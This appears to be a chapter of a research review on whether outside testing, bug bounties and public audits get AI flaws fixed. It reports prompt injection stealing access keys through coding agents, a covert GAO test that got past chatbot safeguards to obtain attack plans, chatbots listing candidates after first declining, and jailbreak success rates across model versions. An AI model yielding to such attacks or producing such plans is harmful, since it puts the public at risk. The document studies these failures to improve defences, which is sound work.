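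Public flaws would be the repaired ones even if publicity had no effect, because testers who practice coordinated disclosure usually hold a flaw back until there is a fix. To tell whether publicity gets flaws repaired, one would need to know whether each fix came before or after publication.

A developer can also fix a flaw without telling the people who need the fix. The researcher Aonan Guan showed that attackers could use prompt injection to steal access keys through AI coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic paid Guan $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum, but none of them published an advisory or obtained a CVE identifier. Customers running older versions had no way of knowing they should update.

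### Who accepts reports, and about what

Some of these outcomes depend on rules that the developer wrote before the report arrived. Piao and colleagues studied those rules at 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found a public channel for reporting flaws at 168 vendors and none at the other 96 (36%). Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI weaknesses.

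Piao and colleagues then divided the text about AI in those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 randomly chosen passages, with strong agreement. The team also collected older versions of the policies to see when vendors had changed them.

They describe three broad profiles:

- *Proactive* (46 vendors). These explain how they handle AI reports. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, simply add AI products or weaknesses to their existing lists. The remaining eight, OpenAI among them when the study was done, keep AI problems out of the bounty but offer another channel for them.
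- *Silent* (115 vendors). These take reports of flaws but have written nothing about AI.
- *Restrictive* (103 vendors). Seven refuse AI reports outright, and the other 96 have no channel.

Vendors' written policies don't always show how they will handle a report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has no policy on AI weaknesses, yet it has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Anthropic and Google are among the vendors with the most encouraging policies, but Rivasseau got a better response from OpenAI. That is only one person's experience, but Piao and colleagues studied what vendors wrote and couldn't see what happened to the reports.

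The gaps are largest among less famous companies. Only 8% of the companies that provide models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of those that sell platforms for data science and machine learning. This makes it hard to report a flaw in a small product that runs on a large developer's model. The flaw may lie in the model, which the product's maker can't change, and the tester may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that the makers of such products either forward reports to the model's developer or tell testers where to send them.

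Even a channel that exists can be hard to find. Rivasseau reports finding no way to send Anthropic a jailbreak other than the user-safety address, but Anthropic did have a separate email address for jailbreaks. Its old disclosure policy, as it stood when Anthropic (2026) retired it on May 7, gave that address after a long list of exclusions that covered ordinary website flaws. Rivasseau's difficulty was probably common, since Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers were unaware of the reporting options, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

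Whether a vendor accepts a report depends heavily on how the tester describes the problem. All nine vendors that mentioned access to other people's data accepted reports about it, and all eight that mentioned unauthorized actions accepted reports about those. Nine of 10 accepted reports of model extraction, which is copying a model by studying its answers. Reports of harmful or insecure output were accepted by 10 of 22, reports of jailbreaks by 3 of 11, and reports of hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, by 1 of 7. These numbers are small and cover only vendors that took a position. The jailbreak figure can't be extended to AI companies in general, because most have never said whether they accept such reports.

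Vendors that mention AI weaknesses often started doing so late. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor accepted reports about it until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Piao and colleagues think the delay was much shorter for prompt injection, but part of their evidence is doubtful. They date the software company Asana's acceptance of "prompt injection" reports to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Willison didn't give the weakness that name until September 2022, so either the date is wrong or Asana meant something else by the term.

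Vendors' reporting rules also don't match the problems that become public. Piao and colleagues linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of all the vendors in the study accepted reports about these problems. The researchers treat this comparison as less precise than their other results. The database depends on news coverage and public submissions, which favor visible failures over less visible break-ins, and the academic papers they used for comparison came from four security conferences. A vendor that adopted a rule late also did not necessarily respond late. It may have accepted AI reports under general wording, found the problems in its own tests, or run a private bounty that outsiders can't see.

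### Are there good reasons to exclude jailbreaks?

Vendors that exclude jailbreaks and harmful output usually give reasons, and some of them are better than others.

OpenAI has argued that model problems don't suit a bug bounty because they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". The argument has some merit. A bounty normally pays once for each flaw, and the case closes when an engineer fixes it. Jailbreaks are harder to count. Shen and colleagues found that slightly rewording a blocked jailbreak can make it work again, so a company that paid for each working example might pay for the same idea many times.

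But this can't be the whole explanation, since nobody has a complete repair for prompt injection either, and most vendors that take a position on it accept reports of it. OpenAI and Microsoft also thought a partial repair was worth making when McDonald and Bar Or told them about the traffic leak. In both cases the user is the victim, and I suspect this matters more to vendors than whether they can fix the problem completely.

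Anthropic has also shown that a developer can make jailbreaks countable by defining them narrowly. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of requests. Participants have to get past a particular set of filters and obtain detailed answers to a fixed list of dangerous biological questions. Anthropic bases the payment on how the answers score on an internal scale. This wouldn't work for every kind of jailbreak, but it shows that developers don't have to exclude all jailbreaks because they are hard to fix.

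Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the session of the person who typed it. This is a fair argument when someone coaxes a chatbot into swearing, but it is much weaker when the answer helps that person hurt someone else, because the victim of a fraud or a poisoning was never in the session. Security teams are used to asking whether one user can reach another user's account or data, and that question doesn't cover harm that happens away from the computer. Google recognizes the problem to some extent, as it keeps a separate channel for reports of abuse.

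Five vendors, including Meta, gave poor reproducibility as a reason. Models can answer the same input differently each time, so an engineer who tries a reported example once may see nothing wrong. The remedy is to run the example many times and report how often it works. Under the new bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced in March, a prompt injection that hijacks an agent counts only if it works at least 50% of the time.

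A threshold gives both sides something they can check, but 50% is high. If a malicious email hijacks an assistant one time in ten, an attacker who sends twenty such emails has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) that at least one works, assuming the attempts are independent. OpenAI's rule would exclude this weakness. Testers also need a fair number of trials to show they have met the threshold, because a weakness with a true success rate of 40% has almost a one-in-three chance of succeeding in at least three of five attempts.

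For harmful output in general, vendors most often said that the model was behaving as expected or that the report showed no real effect on security. Amazon saw such output as a question of responsible use. Piao and colleagues compare chatbots to spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. The comparison is limited because a chatbot can also write the letter. Still, a company could easily get more reports of rude or mistaken answers than it can handle, and it seems reasonable not to pay for each one.

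These are fairly good reasons for not paying for reports, or for paying only in narrow cases, but they do much less to justify leaving the reports unread. Reports that are too minor to fix individually can still show a developer which kinds of failure are becoming more common. Similarly, Piao and colleagues want vendors to track harmful output through a dedicated channel, though they don't ask them to include all of it in their bounties.

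### One report for every affected developer

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes more ambitious changes. Testers would use a standard report format, developers would accept reports of a much broader range of flaws and protect people who report them in good faith, and a shared body would pass each report to every developer it concerns.

The third proposal addresses the burden of reporting the same flaw many times. One weakness often affects several developers, but a later survey of 12 reporting systems by Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Each has a commercial reason not to, so the tester has to notify every company separately. In its old disclosure policy, Anthropic asked anyone who found a flaw in several AI services to send a separate report to each one. The forms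 have 7 to 53 fields and collect different information. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

After this survey, Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, to try to put the first and third proposals into practice. A tester fills in one form, with six required answers and further questions that depend on the kind of flaw. The system turns the answers into a report that other software can read, and the tester chooses which developers, security agencies and databases should get it. The system also warns people not to submit sexual images of children as evidence, since possessing them can be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on this.

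To design the form, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some were security researchers who used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. This is a sensible way to improve a form, but it doesn't show whether using the form will lead developers to fix more flaws. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effect on reporting and on the speed of triage (deciding which reports to handle first) to future research.

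Such a system would probably have helped Rivasseau, who spent weeks looking for the right person at Anthropic. It would also have saved Wu and colleagues a good deal of work, at least with those of the 67 vendors that had somewhere to receive a report. But it could do little about providers that read a report and decline to act, as some did with the traffic leak.

Easier reporting also creates problems for the companies that receive the reports. If one click sends a report to thirty companies, thirty teams have to read it, even if it is wrong. Anthropic warned in its old policy that it might close theoretical reports that came from automated scanners or were written by AI. Longpre and colleagues themselves note that people could abuse a system that sends reports to many companies at once, and that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI keeps no copies by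 default.

### What changed in 2026

At least twenty vendors revised their rules on AI weaknesses in 2024, and more than fifteen did so in the first eight months of 2025, according to Piao and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic made further changes in 2026.

OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, alongside its existing bounty for security flaws. The new program pays for reports of some problems that aren't conventional security flaws. It covers agent hijacking, harmful actions by OpenAI's own agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around its account restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, all eligible problems must involve a design or implementation flaw that leads to material harm.

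The program still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI says it occasionally runs private bounties for particular kinds of harm, such as biological risks, and researchers can apply to take part. It may also make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This softens the old objection about repair, since a tester may now be paid if OpenAI could make a specific change to fix the flaw.

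In May, Anthropic replaced its unpaid disclosure policy with a bug bounty that pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are again out of scope, though people can still email the company about them. The change gave testers of Anthropic's websites and software a reason to look harder, but it offered little to someone in Rivasseau's position.

Both changes affect how a developer receives reports, so they would be changes in practice if they last. Neither company said that an unsolicited report had prompted the changes. The spread of agents could equally have prompted them, because it made the consequences of prompt injection far more serious than they were in 2022.

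The best rewards for jailbreaks are now in programs that testers must apply to join, which makes these programs closer to invited testing. Participants in Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In return, they get free access to a model for testing and the chance of a large payment. They may not publish a jailbreak they found through the program without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

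## What have covert and public-interest tests of chatbots changed?

A tester who reports a weakness privately depends on the developer's willingness to act. A public test also brings in customers, reporters and legislators, who can press a reluctant developer. Two such tests of American chatbots came out within a month of each other in the fall of 2026, one about planning terrorist attacks and the other about voting. Companies responded to both by saying they had improved their products, and the terrorism test also led a senator to announce hearings. Neither test has yet led to a repair that outsiders have confirmed.

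### The covert test

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) began with a request from Senator Maggie Hassan, who wanted to know how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and damage the economy. After talking with experts, the auditors chose two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties and one meant to cause economic damage. They picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. They ran the experiment once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

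All four platforms produced attack plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards triggered at some point, but the auditors got past them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans by doing research, interviewing experts and visiting the places involved. The visits turned up some mistakes, such as misplaced roads (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). GAO still concluded that each plan contained enough to carry out an attack. It withheld its prompts and identified the platforms only by letter.

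One run per platform is enough to support GAO's main claim, that a determined person could get such a plan in the spring of 2026, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that person would succeed. If the four platforms were equally vulnerable and the same effort worked only 60% of the time, all four tests would still succeed about 13% of the time (0.6^4). The results also can't show which platform was safest. With two scenarios and one run per platform, GAO could not tell whether a difference between platforms came from their safeguards, the task, or chance. FedScoop reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models.

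One of the companies later discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. Its representatives counted a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, said that this was almost showing off the safeguards, but the auditors still got the information they wanted.

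The company was counting prompts, while GAO cared about the result of the whole attempt. If 297 of 300 prompts get a safe response, a company that scores each prompt separately will report a 99% success rate, but the other three responses may be all an attacker needs. A fall in the share of harmful responses is therefore weak evidence that a persistent user would now fail.

### What the companies did next

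GAO's test clearly reached the first of the five levels of outcome, acknowledgement. GAO interviewed officials from all four companies, shared its findings with companies that asked for them and published written comments from each. Mascaro reports that Anthropic took the finding seriously and conceded that persistent testers can extract dangerous material from AI products.

It is much harder to tell whether the companies fixed the weaknesses GAO found. All four said they had improved their products since the spring, but that could mean they fixed the specific failures, fixed the whole class of weakness, or worked on something else. Anthropic also said it could not verify GAO's findings. It may well have strengthened its safeguards since then, but it can hardly show that it has repaired a weakness it can't verify. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. That will be true of almost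 any test that takes six months to publish, and it doesn't establish that the newer models would do better.

The companies' reported comments don't describe any change in practice. GAO summarized them as saying they "will continue to improve the safety of their platforms", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it "continues to work diligently" on safety. Anthropic described its existing approach of layering protections on the assumption that any one of them can fail.

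It is even harder to judge whether people are any safer. Attacks of this kind are rare, so even a large reduction in the risk would not show up in a few months of crime figures. GAO acknowledges that the information in the plans wasn't new, but says the platforms made a difference by assembling it within hours instead of weeks or months. If so, a repair would slow an attacker down but wouldn't put the knowledge out of reach. The size of the time saving is uncertain because GAO had no comparison group doing the same task with an ordinary search engine.

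### Would the improvements have happened anyway?

Public embarrassment can't have caused the improvements that the companies described, because their comments appear in a report dated October 16 that GAO did not release to the public until November 18. If the test did cause the improvements, it must have done so through what GAO told the companies privately or through their expectation of bad publicity.

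Ordinary updates are at least as plausible a cause. If we again assume that updates remove a given weakness after 100 days on average, at a constant rate, a weakness that existed in mid-April would have about an 84% chance of being gone by October 16, even if GAO had never contacted anyone. The rate is only an assumption, but a developer can make many changes in six months.

It is hard to separate the audit's effect on OpenAI from other causes. On October 30, two weeks after the date on GAO's report, the company announced new limits on the information about violence and weapons that ChatGPT would give. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) lists the announcement among its related stories. The audit may have prompted the limits, given their timing and subject and the fact that OpenAI had already commented on GAO's findings. But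 OpenAI also said in the announcement that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, so it was also dealing with actual users who worried it. ABC News notes that authorities in Florida and Canada had said gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings. OpenAI therefore had ample reason to tighten its limits without an audit.

GAO could settle part of the question by repeating its test, but one repeat per platform would not be enough. Suppose a persistent tester succeeds 60% of the time and nothing has changed since the spring. Each platform then has a 40% chance of withstanding a single new attempt, and the chance that at least one of the four does is 87%. A company could therefore very probably claim an improvement that had not happened. Ten runs on each platform would take at most 480 hours at the pace of the original test, or about 12 weeks of one person's work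 before any expert checks. That seems feasible for an audit that lasted from December 2025 to October 2026.

### Political pressure as a route to change

The clearest effect of GAO's test so far is political. Hassan will lead the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, and has said that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. A hearing falls outside the five levels because it changes nothing at a developer by itself. It could lead to a practice change if it results in a law, or if companies act to avoid one.

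Hassan had requested the report, so it probably didn't create Hassan's interest in the subject. It also told specialists little they didn't already know. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), published in the month the audit began, had already said that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. The covert test added a specific example that a senator could cite at a hearing, naming four products that most voters recognize.

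Because GAO didn't name the four platforms, customers can't switch to the one that did best, and no company has to explain why it did worse than a rival. The pressure therefore falls on the industry as a whole, and Congress is better placed than customers to apply it.

GAO can do little to follow up on its own. It usually audits federal agencies, recommends changes and tracks whether the agencies make them. This GAO report has no recommendations section, and GAO can't give the companies orders. If Congress doesn't act, the public may hear nothing more about the matter after the companies' assurances.

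A hearing could also produce evidence that outside testers can't get. Senators could ask each company which safeguards it changed after April, when it changed them, and whether its own staff had proposed the changes before GAO contacted it. The answers would help show whether the test had any effect. But a hearing could just as easily dwell on the frightening plans. In a statement on the report, Hassan said that a terrorist can leave an AI platform with "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. The statement did not include GAO's caution that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

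### Tests of voting information

Wrong answers about voting are easier to study than attack plans. Testers can ask thousands of questions without creating anything dangerous, and anyone can check a registration deadline against a state's official website.

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe a far larger test than GAO's in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. By late October, a firm working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had collected 151,872 answers from seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The firm took its questions, which covered 63 close midterm races, word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that they would resemble what voters ask.

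In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained something inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have led a voter to make a mistake such as missing a deadline or voting on the wrong day. One in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The chatbots gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

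NPR covered the study in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) and asked the companies for comment. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes their replies. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their work through an API. The nonprofit said it had checked Claude's API answers against its website answers and found them comparable.

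Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a consumer app may have instructions and filters that the API lacks. The nonprofit's reply answers the objection if its comparison was sound, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders need the figures to judge it. Settling the dispute would take only a small test. If Claude made errors in 20% of its answers on the website and 33% through the API, about 180 answers through each route would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

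Microsoft said it had "made improvements to how Copilot responds to election-related questions". The statement includes no date or measure of success, so the improvements could be anything from one corrected deadline to a new way of retrieving election rules. It also leaves open whether Microsoft had started the work before it heard about the study.

Anthropic was more specific, but about a different problem. It had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its own website to improve how Claude responds to people who ask for voting advice. NPR had tested this separately by asking five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York. All five declined at first, but four produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts. The new instructions could improve Claude's responses to many such requests, so the change could be more than a narrow fix. However, products that other companies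 build on Claude don't automatically get those instructions, and the change doesn't correct a wrong registration deadline.

OpenAI objected that NPR's experiment deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic made a similar point, reporting that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in a sample from one week in September. That is still a thousand requests in every ten million conversations. The figure helps estimate how much harm the weakness does, but it doesn't show whether the weakness exists. It also doesn't count people who asked when or where to vote.

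### Did chatbots get better at election questions?

Testers have been checking chatbots' election answers since at least January 2024. For AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models. About half of the answers were inaccurate, according to Fast Company's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the company Forum AI had asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in two rounds.

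| Test | Date | Products | Answers with factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects | January 2024 | Five models | About half |
| States United, first round | September and October 2025 | Google's AI summaries and ChatGPT | 6.9% and 8.2% |
| States United, second round | January and February 2026 | The same two | 0% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | Nearly 36% of election answers |
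| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Seven products | 13.9% of answers on voting logistics, counting outdated ones |

These figures don't form a trend. ChatGPT made no errors in the second States United round. Eight months later, the other group found that a tenth of ChatGPT's answers on voting were wrong or out of date. ChatGPT may have become worse, the later questions may have been harder, or the two groups may have counted errors differently. Companies and critics could each pick the pair of studies that supported their case.

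The two States United rounds are more comparable because one group ran both. Chance can't explain the drop in errors, because if the error rate had stayed at around 7.6%, the probability of finding no errors in 402 answers would be far below one in a billion. But the first round covered six states and the second only three, so the questions may have become easier.

Many answers in the second round also contained little information. Around February 2, partway through the study, Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links. All 79 answers that the researchers collected through an account with a history of election-skeptic browsing were lists of this kind. A list of links under a nine-word heading can't contain a wrong deadline, so it counts as error-free, but it also doesn't show voters which link to trust. Before the change, 55.6% of Google's summaries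 mentioned the state's official election website, and afterwards none did. States United considered this measure the most important for voters, and Google's product got worse on it in the same month that its recorded error rate fell to zero.

Nobody outside Google knows why it made the change. When States United asked Google's AI, the answer listed accuracy, publishers' concerns and revenue. That is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of its maker's decision without access to the people who made it. The States United report can't have caused the improvement between its two rounds, because it came out after both.

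The larger test recorded another unexplained shift. Across all the answers collected, social media supplied slightly more of the citations than campaign websites, but in October the products cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined. A tester who had complained in September about chatbots' reliance on Instagram could have claimed credit for the change, even if the complaint had no effect.

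### What makes a test persuasive?

The companies' objections help show what these tests lacked. Google could dismiss GAO's result as a finding about old models. Testers can best answer that objection by recording the exact product and version, and testing again when the company replaces it. Consumer chatbots often don't disclose their version, so testers may have to settle for recording the date and type of account and saving every response.

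Anthropic complained that it couldn't verify GAO's findings. Testers can address this by giving the developer full transcripts in private, even when publishing them would be unsafe. Anthropic also asked to review the data behind the Forum AI study, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, wanted the study to make developers give news the same priority as math and coding, but engineers can do little towards that goal if they have only a percentage to work from.

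Repeated runs would answer part of OpenAI's objection. If four chatbots give lists of candidates after two or three prompts, readers need to know whether this happens every time or one time in fifty. Testers should also report how many approaches they tried before one worked. The nonprofit's use of real search suggestions is a good way to learn what ordinary voters see. GAO was testing misuse by terrorists rather than ordinary use, so its test had to include some persistence.

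None of these tests had a good baseline. The 13.9% error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often voters would be misinformed if they didn't ask a chatbot, since they might rely on an old web page or a misinformed neighbor instead. A fair comparison would give one group a chatbot and another a search engine with AI summaries turned off, then check what each group believed about the deadline. GAO could use the same design to compare how long planning takes, with the same experts scoring both groups' work.

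The UK government's AI Security Institute has used a design closer to this. Its *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes research on how using AI to look up political information affected people's knowledge of key issues. This kind of study measures effects on users, whereas an error count gives only indirect evidence of them. But such studies take more time and money, and they can't identify which answer an engineer should correct.

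How much evidence a tester needs depends on whom they have to persuade. An engineer needs transcripts, versions and failure rates to find a weakness and confirm its repair. GAO offered the public none of these, but it got written replies from four leading AI companies and a promise of Senate hearings. The voting study had more than 150,000 answers and named the worst performers, but the companies responded through their press offices. These cases suggest that the severity of a finding and the identity of the tester can matter more to politicians than the strength of the evidence. However, two cases can't establish a rule, and GAO has a standing in Congress that few nonprofits can match.

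## Do products become safer after public tests, or only pass the same test?

GAO ran its covert test once, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvements the companies described would hold up in a second test. Researchers did repeat a test of face analysis products. They tested three companies' products, published the results under the companies' names, and tested again about fifteen months later, adding two companies they had not named. The named products got much better at the tested task, but the improvement did not clearly extend to related tasks. Similarly, early retests of language models found that known jailbreaks had stopped working but new ones still succeeded.

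### Three named companies and two others

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that label a photographed face as male or female. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. About a fifth of the portraits (roughly 271) showed women with darker skin, compared with 4.4% in a US government test set of the time.

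The three services made almost no mistakes about men with lighter skin, but they mislabeled between 21% and 35% of the women with darker skin. The overall averages hid this gap. Microsoft's service, for example, mislabeled only 6% of the whole set.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on August 21, 2018. They added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company.

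| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Women with darker skin, 2017 | Women with darker skin, 2018 | Men with lighter skin, 2017 | Men with lighter skin, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Megvii | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% |
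| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% |

All three named companies had released new versions by then. Microsoft and Megvii had nearly closed the gap, while IBM still mislabeled about one in six women with darker skin. Amazon's error rate for the same group was about twenty times Microsoft's.

Nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't directly compare their improvement with that of the three named companies. Among those three, IBM had the smallest drop in its error rate for women with darker skin, about 18 percentage points. To have improved as much, Amazon would have had to start at 49% and Kairos at 40%, both worse than any of the named companies in 2017. That is possible but not very likely, so the named companies probably did improve faster than Amazon and Kairos. The gaps are too large to be due to chance, which with 271 women would rarely move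 any of these rates by more than about six points.

IBM and Microsoft also cited Buolamwini and Gebru's study when they announced their new versions. Developers rarely credit outsiders, so this is unusually direct evidence that a public test contributed to a fix.

It is harder to show that being named in public prompted the companies to release new versions. The researchers had sent each company the paper on December 19, 2017, with the company names removed, and *The New York Times* covered the results on February 9. Raji and Buolamwini report that IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. If they counted from the private notice, as seems likely, IBM's version came out two weeks after the article and the other two in late June. All three companies therefore received both the private report and bad publicity before their releases, and the study can't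 separate the effects of the two.

The two added companies differed from the named ones in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen large companies with a strong position in the market. Kairos was small and may have had fewer engineers to spare. It was in the retest because it had responded publicly to the first study, so it knew about the problem. It still misclassified more than a fifth of the women with darker skin. Amazon had the resources, but the American Civil Liberties Union had publicly tested its face recognition that summer, and Amazon had responded by defending the technology, so it wasn't an untouched control either.

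Two further details weaken the comparison a little. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so Microsoft may have had easier access to the findings than a company usually has with an outside test. About seven months also passed between the first measurements and the private notice, so any improvement the companies made before they heard of the study counts towards its apparent effect.

Women with darker skin gained the most in percentage points, but the table doesn't show that the companies aimed their repairs at them. These women accounted for 61% to 72% of all the errors in 2017, so almost any improvement would have shown up mainly among them. IBM's error rate fell by half for these women and by nearly two thirds overall, so its repair helped the worst-served group less, in proportion, than it helped everyone else.

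### Did the companies learn the task or the test?

The retest used the same portraits as the original. A company that had trained its system on those portraits could have passed without improving it for other people. Raji and Buolamwini say nobody had yet shared the set with the companies or the public. However, the portraits came from government websites, and the original paper explained how to assemble the set.

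IBM built its own version of the test set and reported an error rate of 3.5% for women with darker skin. The outside retest found 17.0%, nearly five times as high. Most of the difference probably comes from which answers each side counted, so neither figure has to be false. IBM included only answers in which its system had at least 99% confidence, while the retest included every answer. IBM's method is reasonable for a customer who discards uncertain answers, but a customer who uses them all would see an error rate closer to 17.0%.

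Microsoft described a broader repair. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*, the company expanded and revised its training and test data, began collecting more varied photographs, and improved the classifier. Microsoft said this had cut errors by up to 20 times for people with darker skin. The outside retest found errors had fallen by a factor of about 14 for women with darker skin, roughly in line with the company's figure. Revising its test data could also count as a practice change, because it would affect every later version as long as Microsoft kept using the new data.

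Later evidence suggests that the improvement was real but confined to one task. In 2020, some of the same researchers tested commercial face services on several tasks using photographs of celebrities. The gaps between groups had shrunk on gender classification, the task in the original study, but were still large on other tasks. Because the celebrity photographs were new, the companies could not have improved on gender classification just by memorizing the original study's parliamentary portraits.

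One possible innocent explanation is that estimating someone's age from a photograph is harder than labeling the person male or female. A large gap in 2020 could also still have been smaller than the gap in 2017. But few customers need a program to guess a person's gender. A police force, for example, is more likely to want to know whether two photographs show the same person. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on that task in 2019, wrong matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. NIST was surveying the industry rather than retesting the three companies, but its results show that progress on gender classification is little evidence of progress on face matching, the use that worried people most.

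In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until Congress had passed a law. These decisions probably did more to prevent wrongful arrests than a lower error rate on gender would have. But they came during mass protests for racial equity, and the tests were at most one influence among several. Campaigners and members of Congress had been citing Buolamwini and Gebru's results in letters for some time, so the tests may have mattered mainly by giving them a well-documented complaint.

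### Known jailbreaks and fresh ones

A jailbreak is easier to retest than a face classifier, since a tester can paste the same text into each new version of a model. OpenAI kept several dated versions of GPT-3.5 available in 2023, and Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, compared three of them. Takemoto used 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade the model to answer, tried 24 handwritten jailbreaks from the collection by Shen and colleagues on each question, and counted a success if any jailbreak worked.

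The handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on 77% of the questions against the March version, 66% against the June version and 51% against the November version. Takemoto also tested an automated method that writes a new jailbreak for each question, checks the answer, and tries again up to 25 times. It succeeded on more than 80% of the questions against each of the three versions. Its successes against the November version took about four attempts on average.

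OpenAI has long since replaced the models behind these results, but they show why the choice of jailbreaks matters. The handwritten jailbreaks tested whether old attacks still worked, while the automated method tested whether someone could still find an attack that worked. Eight months of updates had made little visible difference to the automated method's success, which should also have fallen if the updates had made the model more resistant in general. The most natural explanation is that OpenAI had learned from publicly circulating jailbreaks.

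Blocking well-known jailbreaks is still useful, because many casual users presumably copy them from someone else. It does little against someone with a program that writes new ones.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On February 16, 2024, OpenAI moved GPT-3.5 users to a newer version. All but one of the jailbreak methods became less successful, and the handwritten ones and most of those that disguise the question largely stopped working. Three automated methods held fairly steady. Results for GPT-4 changed much less, but it kept the same version name throughout, so they mostly tested whether OpenAI was making unannounced changes.

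The same study covered small versions of three successive models from Meta. The averages below come from its results for 160 forbidden questions.

| How the question reached the model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| With one of three popular handwritten jailbreaks | 16% | 1% | 0% |
| With one of four automated methods that use feedback from the model | 48% | 46% | 43% |
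| With the strongest method tested | 88% | 88% | 55% |

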